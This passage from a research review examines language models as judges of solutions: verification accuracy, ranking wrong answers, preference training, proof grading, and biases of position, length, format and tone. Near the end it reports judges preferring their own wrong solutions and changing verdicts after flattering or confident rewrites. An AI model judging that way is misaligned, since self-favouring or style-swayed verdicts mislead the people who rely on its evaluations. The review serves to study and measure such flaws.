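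The two percentages do not show that checking is easier than solving, because they have different baselines. A coin toss labels half of all steps correctly but doesn't write correct steps. The labelling rules also widen the gap. A step counts as wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step, so one early mistake can make most of a solution count as wrong, while a judge that notices the mistake can label all the later steps correctly. When the task was to name the first wrong step, GPT-5 succeeded on 63% of the flawed solutions and Claude on 26%. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at checking than at solving on other tasks, including multiple-choice questions and programming. That comparison also depends on the baselines, and on how many of the solutions shown to the judge are right.

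The results for whole solutions are more informative about problems that models fail. Only 42 of the 200 solutions had no errors, so the problems were often too hard for the models that wrote the solutions. GPT-5 approved 36 of the 42 and rejected 148 of the other 158. It was right 92% of the time, whereas rejecting every solution would have been right 79% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can find errors in solutions to very hard problems. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 can recognise a correct solution to a problem it fails to solve itself, because the 42 error-free solutions are probably to the easier problems.

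### Errors that judges miss

Weaker judges approved almost everything in *Hard2Verify*. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, approved 98% of the right steps and 90% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found instead that difficulty mainly lowers the approval of right solutions. The results may differ because strong models wrote all the solutions in *Hard2Verify*, and most were proofs, so a judge often had no final answer to compare with its own. The strength of the model that wrote a solution also mattered within the test, where all three judges found Claude's errors the easiest to catch.

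Many of the missed errors were gaps in the argument, like the forgotten case in the problem about primes. An open model from ByteDance approved two steps with such gaps. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then used it as if it held for all inputs. In the other, Claude divided a proof into cases and dealt with only some of them.

Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 approved in *AdvancedMathBench*, 74 had errors of reasoning, such as unjustified leaps, and 25 had structural errors, such as incomplete arguments. These may simply be the most common errors in the set rather than the hardest to spot. Comparing two judges on the same proofs avoids this problem. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much weaker prover, approved 34 proofs with a wrong overall strategy, while GPT-5.5 approved 11, about a third as many. Greater ability helped less with errors of reasoning, where Intern-S2-Preview-35B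 approved 152 invalid proofs and GPT-5.5 approved 74, about half as many.

More time to reason helps a judge. In *Hard2Verify*, the balanced F1 score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, majority votes over as many as 16 quick attempts made almost no difference, as would happen if every attempt overlooked the same gap in a solution.

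Sharing objections may work better than voting. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), three copies of gpt-oss-120b listed errors independently, then either debated their lists or passed them to a judge that checked and merged them. This beat Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each working alone, by up to 12 points. Opus found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. It may have recognised more, because the prompt asked for a list of specific defects instead of a label for every step. A judge that reported where an error began, but not every step that depended on it, would lose credit. The prompt mattered less for GPT-5.4, which scored 83.9 with it and 85.3 with the original prompt, no better than GPT-5's 85.8.

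### From labels to comparisons

All these results concern labels for single solutions or steps, but there is an exact link to pairwise comparison. Suppose a judge labels both solutions in a right-wrong pair, chooses the one it approves, and tosses a coin if the labels are the same. Its comparison accuracy is then

(true positive rate + true negative rate)/2,

which is its balanced accuracy on such pairs. The table shows the calculation for a judge that approves 90% of right solutions and rejects 40% of wrong ones, assuming that the two labels are independent.

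| Right solution | Wrong solution | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Rejected | 36% | Correct |
| Approved | Approved | 54% | Coin toss |
| Rejected | Rejected | 4% | Coin toss |
| Rejected | Approved | 6% | Incorrect |

The accuracy is 36% plus half of 58%, or 65%, which is about the level at which Zhou and colleagues' judges stopped improving on hard mathematics problems. By the same formula, even if Qwen2.5-72B approved every right solution, it could choose correctly in at most 84% of pairs when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the wrong solution, and in at most 58.5% when Qwen3-32B wrote it.

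A direct comparison can improve on this because the judge doesn't have to pick at random when two solutions get the same score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that judges often give two complex solutions the same score, so ties like those in the table are common. If the judge in the example could settle three quarters of its ties correctly by comparing the solutions directly, its accuracy would rise from 65% to about 80%.

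The judge can choose correctly between two solutions by recognising the right one or by finding the error in the wrong one, so it can succeed even if it fails at one of these. The judge that got 1/5 for the problem about the two bags would reject the correct answer, 1/3, if it saw that answer alone. When it compares 1/3 with 1/2, its own answer favours neither, and it can still examine the arguments. Its own answer would mislead it only if the wrong solution also said 1/5. Difficult problems should therefore make comparisons less unreliable than labels, except where there are few possible answers and the judge is likely to share the author's mistake.

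A second solution may also expose the kind of gap that strong authors leave, as solution A does for B in the counting question. But the comparison could make a judge more likely to err if a weak model wrote the right solution clumsily and a strong model wrote the wrong one well. JudgeBench avoids such pairs by taking both solutions from the same model, so its scores are little evidence of how judges handle them.

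## Can a model tell which of two wrong solutions is better?

On the hardest problems, a model may produce no correct solution, so a judge can only compare wrong ones. This happens often when researchers train models by reinforcement learning. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) describes a common method in which a model writes a group of attempts at each problem and learns from the differences between their rewards. With 16 attempts per group, nearly 45% of the groups contained no correct answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. Every attempt in such a group earns a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. If a judge could tell which failed attempt came closest, the model could learn from these groups too.

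In 2024, Yao and colleagues ran the first direct test of this ability. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, all much weaker than current models, each wrote ten answers to every question. The researchers discarded the correct answers, formed pairs from the rest and had the same three models judge them.

### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Each of the four tasks had its own measure of how close a wrong answer came.

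| Task | What the model has to do | Measure of closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Choose names for three blanks so that a list of facts holds | Share of the blanks filled correctly |
| NLGraph | Find the shortest route through a network | Excess length of the proposed route |
| Bio Generation | Write a biography of a named person | Share of statements that Wikipedia passages support |
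| COM² | Answer a multiple-choice question about everyday situations | Plausibility score from Vera, a separate model |

For routes, the measure is

closeness = 1 − (length − shortest)/(longest − shortest),

where "longest" is the longest route that visits no point twice. If the shortest route has length 5 and the longest 15, a route of length 8 scores 0.7 and one of length 11 scores 0.4.

Some of these measures are more trustworthy than others. Anyone can count blanks and add up route lengths, although neither measure reflects the reasoning. Vera's plausibility scores are a model's guesses, so a judgement that differs from them may be correct. Biographies are rarely right or wrong as a whole, and the researchers treated one as correct if more than 90% of its statements had support.

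### Four ways to get a preference

The simplest method picks whichever answer appears more often among the ten samples. Another uses token probability, the probability the model assigns to each piece of text in an answer, and picks the answer with the higher total. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reasons briefly and then chooses which answer is more correct. An order-swap check can then discard verdicts that change when the answers swap places. In the last method, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the higher score wins. The researchers could then keep only the pairs with the largest score gaps.

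The table shows the share of preferences that agreed with the measure of closeness, across all tasks and all three authors' answers. GPT-4o was the judge in the last six rows, and its token probabilities were available only for its own answers.

| Method | Pairs kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 50% | 48.8% |
| Prefer the more frequent answer | 50% | 55.9% |
| Token probability | 10% | 57.4% |
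| Comparison in one order | All | 56.2% |
| Comparison, same verdict in both orders | About 60% | 62.4% |
| Score | All | 39.3% |
| Score | 50% | 64.1% |
| Score | 10% | 70.9% |

GPT-4o could rank wrong answers better than chance, but not by much unless it could skip the difficult pairs. Out of 1,000 pairs, the order-swap check would leave about 600, with about 373 in the right order. Keeping only the 10% with the largest score gaps would leave 100 pairs, with about 71 in the right order. Discarding pairs this way may be worthwhile for training data, because wrong answers are easy to produce, but it doesn't help someone who needs a verdict on one particular pair.

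The weaker judges did no better than guessing when they had to compare every pair. Llama 3 8B was right 49.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 49.4%.

Yao and colleagues conclude that scores work better than comparisons, and their best result comes from scores. But the advantage is small when the two methods discard similar numbers of pairs. Scores reach 64.1% accuracy with half the pairs kept, and comparisons reach 62.4% with 60% kept. Scores without a cutoff reach only 39.3%, mostly because ties counted as errors, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4o usually preferred the worse answer.

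The scores were also partly comparisons, because GPT-4o scored five answers to the same question in one prompt. In a smaller test on the blanks and the routes, with half of the pairs kept, accuracy was 66.9% when the judge scored five answers at once and 62.0% when it scored each answer alone. Having the alternatives in the prompt seems to help a judge rank wrong answers, even when it gives each one a separate score.

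On harder tasks, comparisons did better than scores. The researchers added more difficult network problems, such as finding the largest possible flow between two points, and chess puzzles with four moves to choose from. The judges solved about 20% of the network problems and 46% of the chess puzzles, where guessing gives 25%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 54.1% with the largest score gaps, but only from 62.4% to 56.8% with consistent comparisons. These tasks are closer to the case of a judge that can't solve the problem, and neither method was far above chance on them.

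### Near misses and hopeless attempts

The puzzles with three blanks allow a direct comparison between right-wrong and wrong-wrong pairs. The next table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores on these puzzles, using only the half of the pairs with the largest score gaps.

| Correct blanks in the two answers | Kind of pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | Right-wrong | 91.7% |
| 3 and 1 | Right-wrong | 89.5% |
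| 3 and 2 | Right-wrong | 72.4% |
| 2 and 0 | Wrong-wrong | 81.2% |
| 2 and 1 | Wrong-wrong | 76.4% |
| 1 and 0 | Wrong-wrong | 50.8% |

GPT-4o was more reliable at ranking an answer with two correct blanks above one with none than at ranking a perfect answer above a near miss. The size of the difference between the answers therefore mattered at least as much as whether one of them was right. But GPT-4o could not tell an answer with one correct blank from one with none, which is a serious limitation if most attempts at a very hard problem are badly wrong.

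Many of these verdicts also concern questions the judge could answer. If GPT-4o can produce the correct names, it can rank two of Llama's wrong answers by counting the blanks each one fills correctly. GPT-4o's own wrong answers provide a better test, because it had failed each of those questions at least twice in ten attempts.

Yao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy was about 20% lower on its own answers than on the other models' answers. In a simple average over the four tasks, accuracy drops from 71% to 52% for the largest score gaps, and from 62% to 52% for consistent comparisons. The first drop may be exaggerated because it includes an accuracy of 40% on GPT-4o's own answers to the blanks. That figure probably rests on only about ten pairs, since the figures for six judges there are nearly all multiples of 20%. Without the blanks, the first drop is from 67% to 56%.

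Ranking the pairs seems to have been possible, since Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, ranked GPT-4o's wrong answers correctly 65% of the time by the same simple average, or 60% without the blanks. A likely explanation is that GPT-4o made the same mistakes again while judging and preferred the answers that shared them.

Across tasks and judges, accuracy on wrong-wrong pairs rose with the judge's accuracy at answering the questions and fell with its confidence in its own answers. These correlations come from only three models, so they are weak evidence about models in general. They fit the results on right-wrong pairs, where judges did worst when they had to rely on their own wrong answer.

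### Training on wrong answers only

Yao and colleagues then used the preferences to train Llama 3 8B. Their method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), makes a model more likely to write the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. For each pair it minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

Here a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The constant β controls how strongly the model responds, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

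Each training run used 4,000 pairs of wrong answers. GPT-4o supplied most of the preferences, so Llama learned mostly from a stronger model's judgement instead of its own. For comparison, the researchers also trained Llama on pairs ordered by the measures of closeness, which amounts to using perfect labels. The table shows Llama's accuracy gains in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

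| Source of the preferences | Pairs of Llama's own answers | Pairs of answers by all three models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, consistent comparisons | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, largest 50% of score gaps | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o, largest 10% of score gaps | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Measures of closeness | 4.1 | 4.9 |

The eight runs gained 4.5 points on average, even though every preferred answer in the training data was wrong. The gain was largest on routes, at about 8 points, and smallest on the everyday-situations task, at about 1 point.

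Surprisingly, perfect labels did no better than average. At the start of training, the term in square brackets is zero for every pair, so all pairs have equal weight, and a wrong label pushes the model in the opposite direction to a right one. If a share p of the labels is right and the errors are random, the net push towards less wrong answers is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, times the push from perfect labels. Labels that are 70% right should therefore provide only 40% of that push. Yet the runs with the largest score gaps, whose labels were about 70% right, gained more than the runs with perfect labels. Yao and colleagues found no significant correlation between the accuracy of the preferences and the gain in correct answers.

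This weakens the claim that the model learned from the verdicts. Any training on these tasks may have helped, for example by making Llama's answers more orderly. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to train on random or reversed preferences, and they report no such run. The test sets were also small, with roughly 60 questions for three of the tasks and 40 for the routes, so differences of two or three points between runs could be due to chance.

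Alternatively, accuracy may be a poor measure of how useful the preferences are. In pairs with large score gaps, one answer is clearly better, and training on these pairs may help more than training on correctly labelled pairs of nearly equal answers. GPT-4o's judgements could also reflect better reasoning that the measures of closeness ignore.

On college science and medical questions, for which the researchers had no measure of how close a wrong answer was to the right one, training on wrong-wrong pairs brought no clear improvement and often made the model slightly worse. For the blanks, right-wrong pairs raised Llama's accuracy from 55.5% to 80.5%, while wrong-wrong pairs raised it to at most 62.7%. For routes, however, the best run with wrong-wrong pairs (30.3%) beat the best with right-wrong pairs alone (26.8%).

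### Does the direction of the preference matter?

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of whether a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to a weaker one. In a simple demonstration, they trained a small Llama model on pairs of responses that differed in their number of section headings. The model originally wrote about 6 headings per response, but after it learned to prefer responses with 3 headings to responses with 2, it wrote 81. With the preferences reversed, it wrote about 1. As a control, they also trained it on pairs with equal numbers of headings, and it still wrote 6. The model had learned the direction of the difference and extrapolated far beyond the examples.

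The effect on general ability was much smaller. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The 8B model's average score on eight benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, but fell by 0.7 when they reversed the preferences. The direction of the preferences therefore matters, though these responses included both good and bad ones, whereas Yao and colleagues used only wrong answers.

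In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues labelled pairs without a judge by always preferring the response from the larger of two small models. This rule agreed with GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of pairs and worked about as well for training, with an average benchmark score of 63.4, compared with 62.9 for GPT-4o's labels. For training data, judging each pair may therefore add little if we already know which model is usually better. But the rule can't rank several attempts by the same model, as a judge would have to do in reinforcement learning when every attempt in a group is wrong.

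Other experiments suggest that ordinary DPO is sensitive to wrong labels. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports that randomly reversing some of the preferences in training on school-level mathematics lowered the model's win rate from 58.7% with clean labels to 56.2% with 10% reversed, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%. A judge's errors may do less harm than random ones, because a judge errs mostly on pairs of similar quality, while random reversals also affect pairs in which one answer is far better. Changing the training method can also help. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a version of DPO that gives less weight to suspicious labels, and its results didn't decline as the share of reversed labels rose from 10% to 30%.

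Rewarding the best of several wrong attempts can teach a model to repeat it. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that when a training method compares each attempt with the group's average, a wrong attempt gets a positive signal whenever its reward is above that average. If four wrong attempts receive rewards of −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.5, the average is −0.8, so the last attempt counts as 0.3 above it and the model becomes more likely to repeat it. *CoRPO* argues that a failed attempt should never receive a positive signal. That rule would also discard some of the information in a good ranking of failures.

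### What "better" means for proofs

A proof often has no final answer, so graders can't score a wrong one by how close its answer is to the correct one. Competition graders instead give partial credit, usually on a scale from 0 to 7. One problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a non-real root. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) give a marking scheme for it in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. A proof that stops after showing that two related polynomials share a zero coefficient can get at most 3 points. One that continues to the end but relies on a flawed proof of the last lemma can get 5. Both proofs fail, but the second is better because it completes more of the argument.

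This order depends partly on the marking scheme. OpenAI's o3 agreed less with the experts when it used a newly generated scheme instead of the one they had used. Fair credit is also hard to assign when a proof takes an unusual route. *RefGrader* (2025) notes that a judge that can solve a problem one way may still not know how much progress an attempt by another method has made. To rank two failed proofs, a judge may therefore need to know whether each approach could have worked.

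Many collections of graded proofs can't be used to test whether a model can tell which of two wrong solutions is better. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), experts labelled each proof only as correct or incorrect, so the labels don't rank the incorrect ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ranks proofs by quality, but only after removing the incorrect ones.

Ma and colleagues collected expert scores for 435 proofs from three models that each attempted 145 competition problems. Even the strongest models scored 6 or more on fewer than 30% of the problems, so probably at least half of the pairs of proofs for the same problem contain two seriously flawed proofs. Judges scored each proof separately, and the researchers checked whether these scores ranked each problem's proofs in the same order as the experts' scores did. Their measure, *Kendall's tau*, is the share of pairs in the right order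 minus the share in the wrong order, adjusted for ties. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Judge | Tau, problem and proof only | Tau, with reference solution and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| o4-mini | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.44 means that o3 put about 72% of pairs in the right order without any help. This is better than GPT-4o's results on wrong answers in 2024, and o3 could not skip the difficult pairs. But the figure includes some easier pairs, with one good proof and one bad one, so o3's accuracy on pairs of failed proofs may be lower.

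Giving o3 the reference solution and marking scheme improved its scoring of proofs more than its ranking of them. Its average error fell from 1.7 points to 1.0, while tau rose only from 0.44 to 0.50. Scoring and ranking can differ because a judge that gives every proof an extra point is wrong about every score but still ranks the proofs perfectly.

The actual errors varied with the quality of the proof. Without the extra material, o3 scored poor proofs about 1.7 points higher than it did with the material, and good proofs about 0.8 points lower. Two proofs that deserved 1 and 6 points would then get about 2.7 and 5.2, which preserves their order but halves the gap between them. A smaller gap makes random variation in the scores more likely to reverse the order. On problems that o3 could not solve well, it scored proofs 1.4 points higher without the material. Of the 20 proofs whose two scores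 differed most, 80% looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental error. One such proof got 7 points without the material and 1 point with it.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, controlled the size of the errors directly. They took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and planted mistakes that should lower the score by a chosen number of points, producing 48 flawed solutions. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises a disagreement by the square of its size in points. Two experts reached 0.76. None of 14 models exceeded 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution, and all stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme. This measure depends on the scores as well as their order, so a consistently generous judge would do badly even if it ranked the solutions perfectly.

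A model may find the errors in both solutions and still rank them differently from a person. *When LLMs Help – and Hurt – Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports that two human graders gave the same rating for solution quality 87% of the time, while a model agreed with the more senior grader 67% of the time. The humans disagreed mostly because one of them had missed an error. The model often found the error but treated it as more serious than the humans did, or marked a student down for using a different method from the instructor's. If two failed proofs use different methods, marking one down for its method can reverse their ranking.

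A judge can also rank answers fairly well when the solution it marks against is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges a deliberately false solution as a reference for marking physics exam answers. Some correct answers then received almost no marks, but the rank correlation between Gemini's marks and those of human examiners fell only from 0.85 without a reference to 0.74 with the false one. Gemini could probably solve many of these school and textbook questions, so it had its own knowledge to check the reference against. A judge that can't solve the problem has much less knowledge with which to correct a false reference.

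## What biases and noise do the verdicts carry?

Suppose a judge chooses correctly in 70% of right-wrong pairs. If its mistakes are random slips that differ from call to call, a researcher can ask for each verdict three times and take the majority, which is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%.

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces *noise*, which is variation between calls, but not *bias*, which is a tendency that pushes verdicts in the same direction each time. If a judge is right on 70% of pairs and a misconception leads it to the same wrong choice every time on the rest, the majority of three votes is right on the same 70%.

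### How much repeated voting helps

A judge's verdicts vary a little even when the model and the comparison stay the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) sent the same comparisons to four judges ten times each, with the setting for output randomness at zero. The share of verdicts that changed between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the noisiest judge. On one set of user questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% of its verdicts. All of these changes came from roughly one comparison in eight, and on those comparisons it changed about 40% of its verdicts. The noise mostly averaged out when Gemini ranked ten models, and none of them switched between beating and losing to the reference model in any run.

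Voting removes only this kind of error. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between errors in a judge's repeated votes on the same pair. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the votes on each pair are all right or all wrong. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions better but the other may look more attractive, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for models from the Chinese company MiniMax. In their fitted statistical model, a correlation of 0.7 would reduce the gain in the opening example from 8.4 points to 0.4. Qwen3-1.7B's actual accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

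Other judges gain more from repeated votes. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the majority verdict from three runs agreed with human labels more often than an average single run, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it beat even the best single run. Turning off the randomness made every run identical but lowered accuracy. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that three to five votes give most of the benefit.

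### Position bias

A small addition to the Bradley-Terry model describes position bias. Let d be how much better the first solution seems to the judge than the second, and let b be the pull of first place. Then

log(P(first)/P(second)) = d + b.

Statisticians added such order effects to the Bradley-Terry model in the 1970s, and *DIAL* (2026) applies the idea to language models. A negative b means the judge favours whichever solution comes second.

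Suppose the right solution seems better by 0.4 and b is 1.0. When the right solution comes first, the log-odds of choosing it are 1.4, a probability of 80%. When it comes second, d is −0.4 and the log-odds of choosing the first solution are 0.6, so the judge is right only 35% of the time. Its average accuracy over both orders is 58%, compared with 60% if b were zero. Position bias therefore lowers accuracy only slightly on average if the order is random, but greatly if the right solution tends to come second.

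The order-swap check keeps a verdict only if the judge chooses the same solution in both orders. In the example, both verdicts are right 28% of the time (0.80 × 0.35) and both are wrong 13% of the time (0.20 × 0.65). The check keeps 41% of pairs, and 68% of the verdicts on those pairs are right.

The next table keeps b at 1.0 and changes how much better the right solution seems.

| Advantage of the right solution | Accuracy when it is first | Accuracy when it is second | Average | Pairs kept | Accuracy on kept pairs |
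|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 98% | 88% | 93% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 73% | 84% | 71% | 98% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 35% | 58% | 41% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 29% | 52% | 39% | 55% |

The same pull toward the first solution matters more as the right solution's advantage shrinks. Once that advantage is smaller than b, a right solution in second place loses more often than it wins. This may happen on a hard problem, because the judge can't clearly tell which solution is better.

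The accuracy on kept pairs is 1/(1 + e^(−2d)), with d measured from the right solution's side, and doesn't depend on b. In the example, an unbiased judge would also be right on 69% of the pairs it kept, but it would keep 52% of pairs instead of 41%. So the improvement comes from requiring two matching verdicts, and the bias only reduces how many pairs pass. Tossing a coin for the discarded pairs gives every pair a verdict, but accuracy returns to exactly 58%. When a misconception makes the wrong solution seem better, the check lowers accuracy. If the wrong solution seems better by 0.4, 42% of single verdicts are right, but only 31% of the verdicts that pass the check.

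### Position bias in practice

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) shows that the order of the solutions, and not only noise, can change a verdict. The study tested four small open judges with randomness turned off. On 100 pairs from JudgeBench, repeating the comparison in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the solutions changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

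On the 534 JudgeBench pairs that all four judges could process, 32% to 50% of verdicts changed with the order of the two answers. The judges' first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, and on 47% to 51% of the rest. On MT-Bench, which is mostly easier, 17% to 38% of verdicts changed.

Larger judges show a similar difference. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the median rate of changed verdicts across 16 judges rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Both scored about 96% on JudgeBench, so the right solution probably seemed clearly better to them, and the model predicts few changes in that case. The rate depends on how hard the pair is for the particular judge.

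A judge can be consistent over repeated calls and still have a strong position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, yet it favoured one position, choosing it about 69% of the time. In the model, this requires a pull of at least 0.8. Noise alone also can't explain some of the results from swapping the order of the solutions. In a preliminary test by Feng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B contradicted itself on 76% of pairs, whereas a judge that picked at random between first, second and tie would contradict itself on 67%.

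The direction and size of position bias vary with both the task and the judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) fitted a position term to verdicts on summaries and got about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the 908 cases where Haiku's verdict depended on the order, it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured only a slight bias in Haiku. Researchers therefore have to measure position bias on the kind of problem the judge will assess.

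Showing each pair in random order stops the bias from favouring one author across a large set of pairs, but the bias can still affect each verdict. If the judge's probabilities are available, subtracting the log-odds in one order from those in the other cancels b and leaves 2d, so every pair is decided by which solution seems better to the judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training methods that reward a judge for verdicts that are correct and consistent across orders.

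The order-swap check requires judging every pair twice. To reduce that work, Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which verdicts would change, using the judge's internal activity just before its first verdict. Given one pair whose verdict changes and one whose verdict doesn't, their predictor gave the first a higher risk 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. That could help someone choose which pairs to judge twice, but it would miss many pairs whose verdicts change.

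The check is most useful when abstaining is an option. *Rehearse* (2026) had judges predict which proposed changes in automated research would work, before anyone ran them. Verdicts that passed the check were right 79.5% of the time when the judge had no record of earlier attempts, and 84.2% with the paper's own method. The check also cut the spread between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points.

### Length and style

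An order swap can't reveal a preference for length, because a long solution stays long in either place.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A positive result means that the judge favours longer answers, and a negative one means that it favours shorter ones. This test can be used wherever there is an answer key.

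*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models for length bias on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The researchers had a model rewrite solutions to be two or three times longer while keeping the same final answer. After testing the reward models, they applied a correction meant to cancel the effect of length.

| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution verbose | Concise, corrected | Verbose, corrected |
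|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, favours longer solutions by 34 points, while AllenAI-Llama-8B favours shorter ones by 25. The correction shrinks AllenAI-Llama-8B's gap to about 6 points and raises its accuracy. It almost eliminates DeBERTa's gap, but DeBERTa's accuracy falls below 50% in both columns, so its earlier 83.7% came from preferring long solutions rather than from an ability to tell which solution was correct.

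Prompted judges also differ in the direction of their length bias. Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so the right verdict was a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was missing its end, all five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of pairs.

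Norman and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Across 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation between difference in length and verdict never exceeded 0.011. But the judges compared ordinary MT-Bench answers, which differ in quality as well as length, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of padding. Stronger judges do seem less sensitive to padding. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of adding harmless padding as 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

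Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. Five judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, which added formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four strongly favoured markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, so markdown wasn't clearly easier to read.

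Soumik's most effective remedy combined an order swap with a list of criteria and step-by-step reasoning. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, to about 70% for both. These figures measure overall agreement, so they don't show how much of the preference for markdown remained. Rewriting both solutions in one format would remove the formatting cue, but the rewriting model could repair or introduce an error, and a fluent argument would still look better than a clumsy one.

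### Confident tone

A judge can also prefer a wrong solution because it is written in a confident tone. Researchers test for this by rewriting the wrong solution to sound confident, without changing its content, and checking whether the judge's accuracy falls.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of an assertive tone using instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. In each pair, one response followed all three instructions and the other broke at least one. The prompt told the judges to consider only whether the responses followed the instructions, but Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B still made many more mistakes in these comparisons after the researchers made the worse response more assertive. Mistakes increased most when that response broke only one or two instructions, so a confident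 tone, like position, has more influence when the real difference between the responses is small.

They then tested confident, wordy and flattering rewrites of MT-Bench answers that a judge had rejected. When asked again, the judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases. This figure is harder to interpret, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a rewritten answer may really be better. The researchers also report no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some verdicts may have changed simply because the wording did.

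Telling a judge to ignore tone is not enough. Rewriting both solutions in a neutral tone is more direct, but it carries the same risks as rewriting their format. Letting the judge reason before its verdict might also help, but Tripathi and colleagues left that for later work.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

A model may prefer its own solutions because they are better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used problems with known answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. Eleven judges compared their own solutions with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

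Qwen2.5-72B compared its own solutions to MATH problems with other solutions, in pairs where exactly one was right. When it preferred its own solution, that solution was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong they tended to prefer their own solution more.

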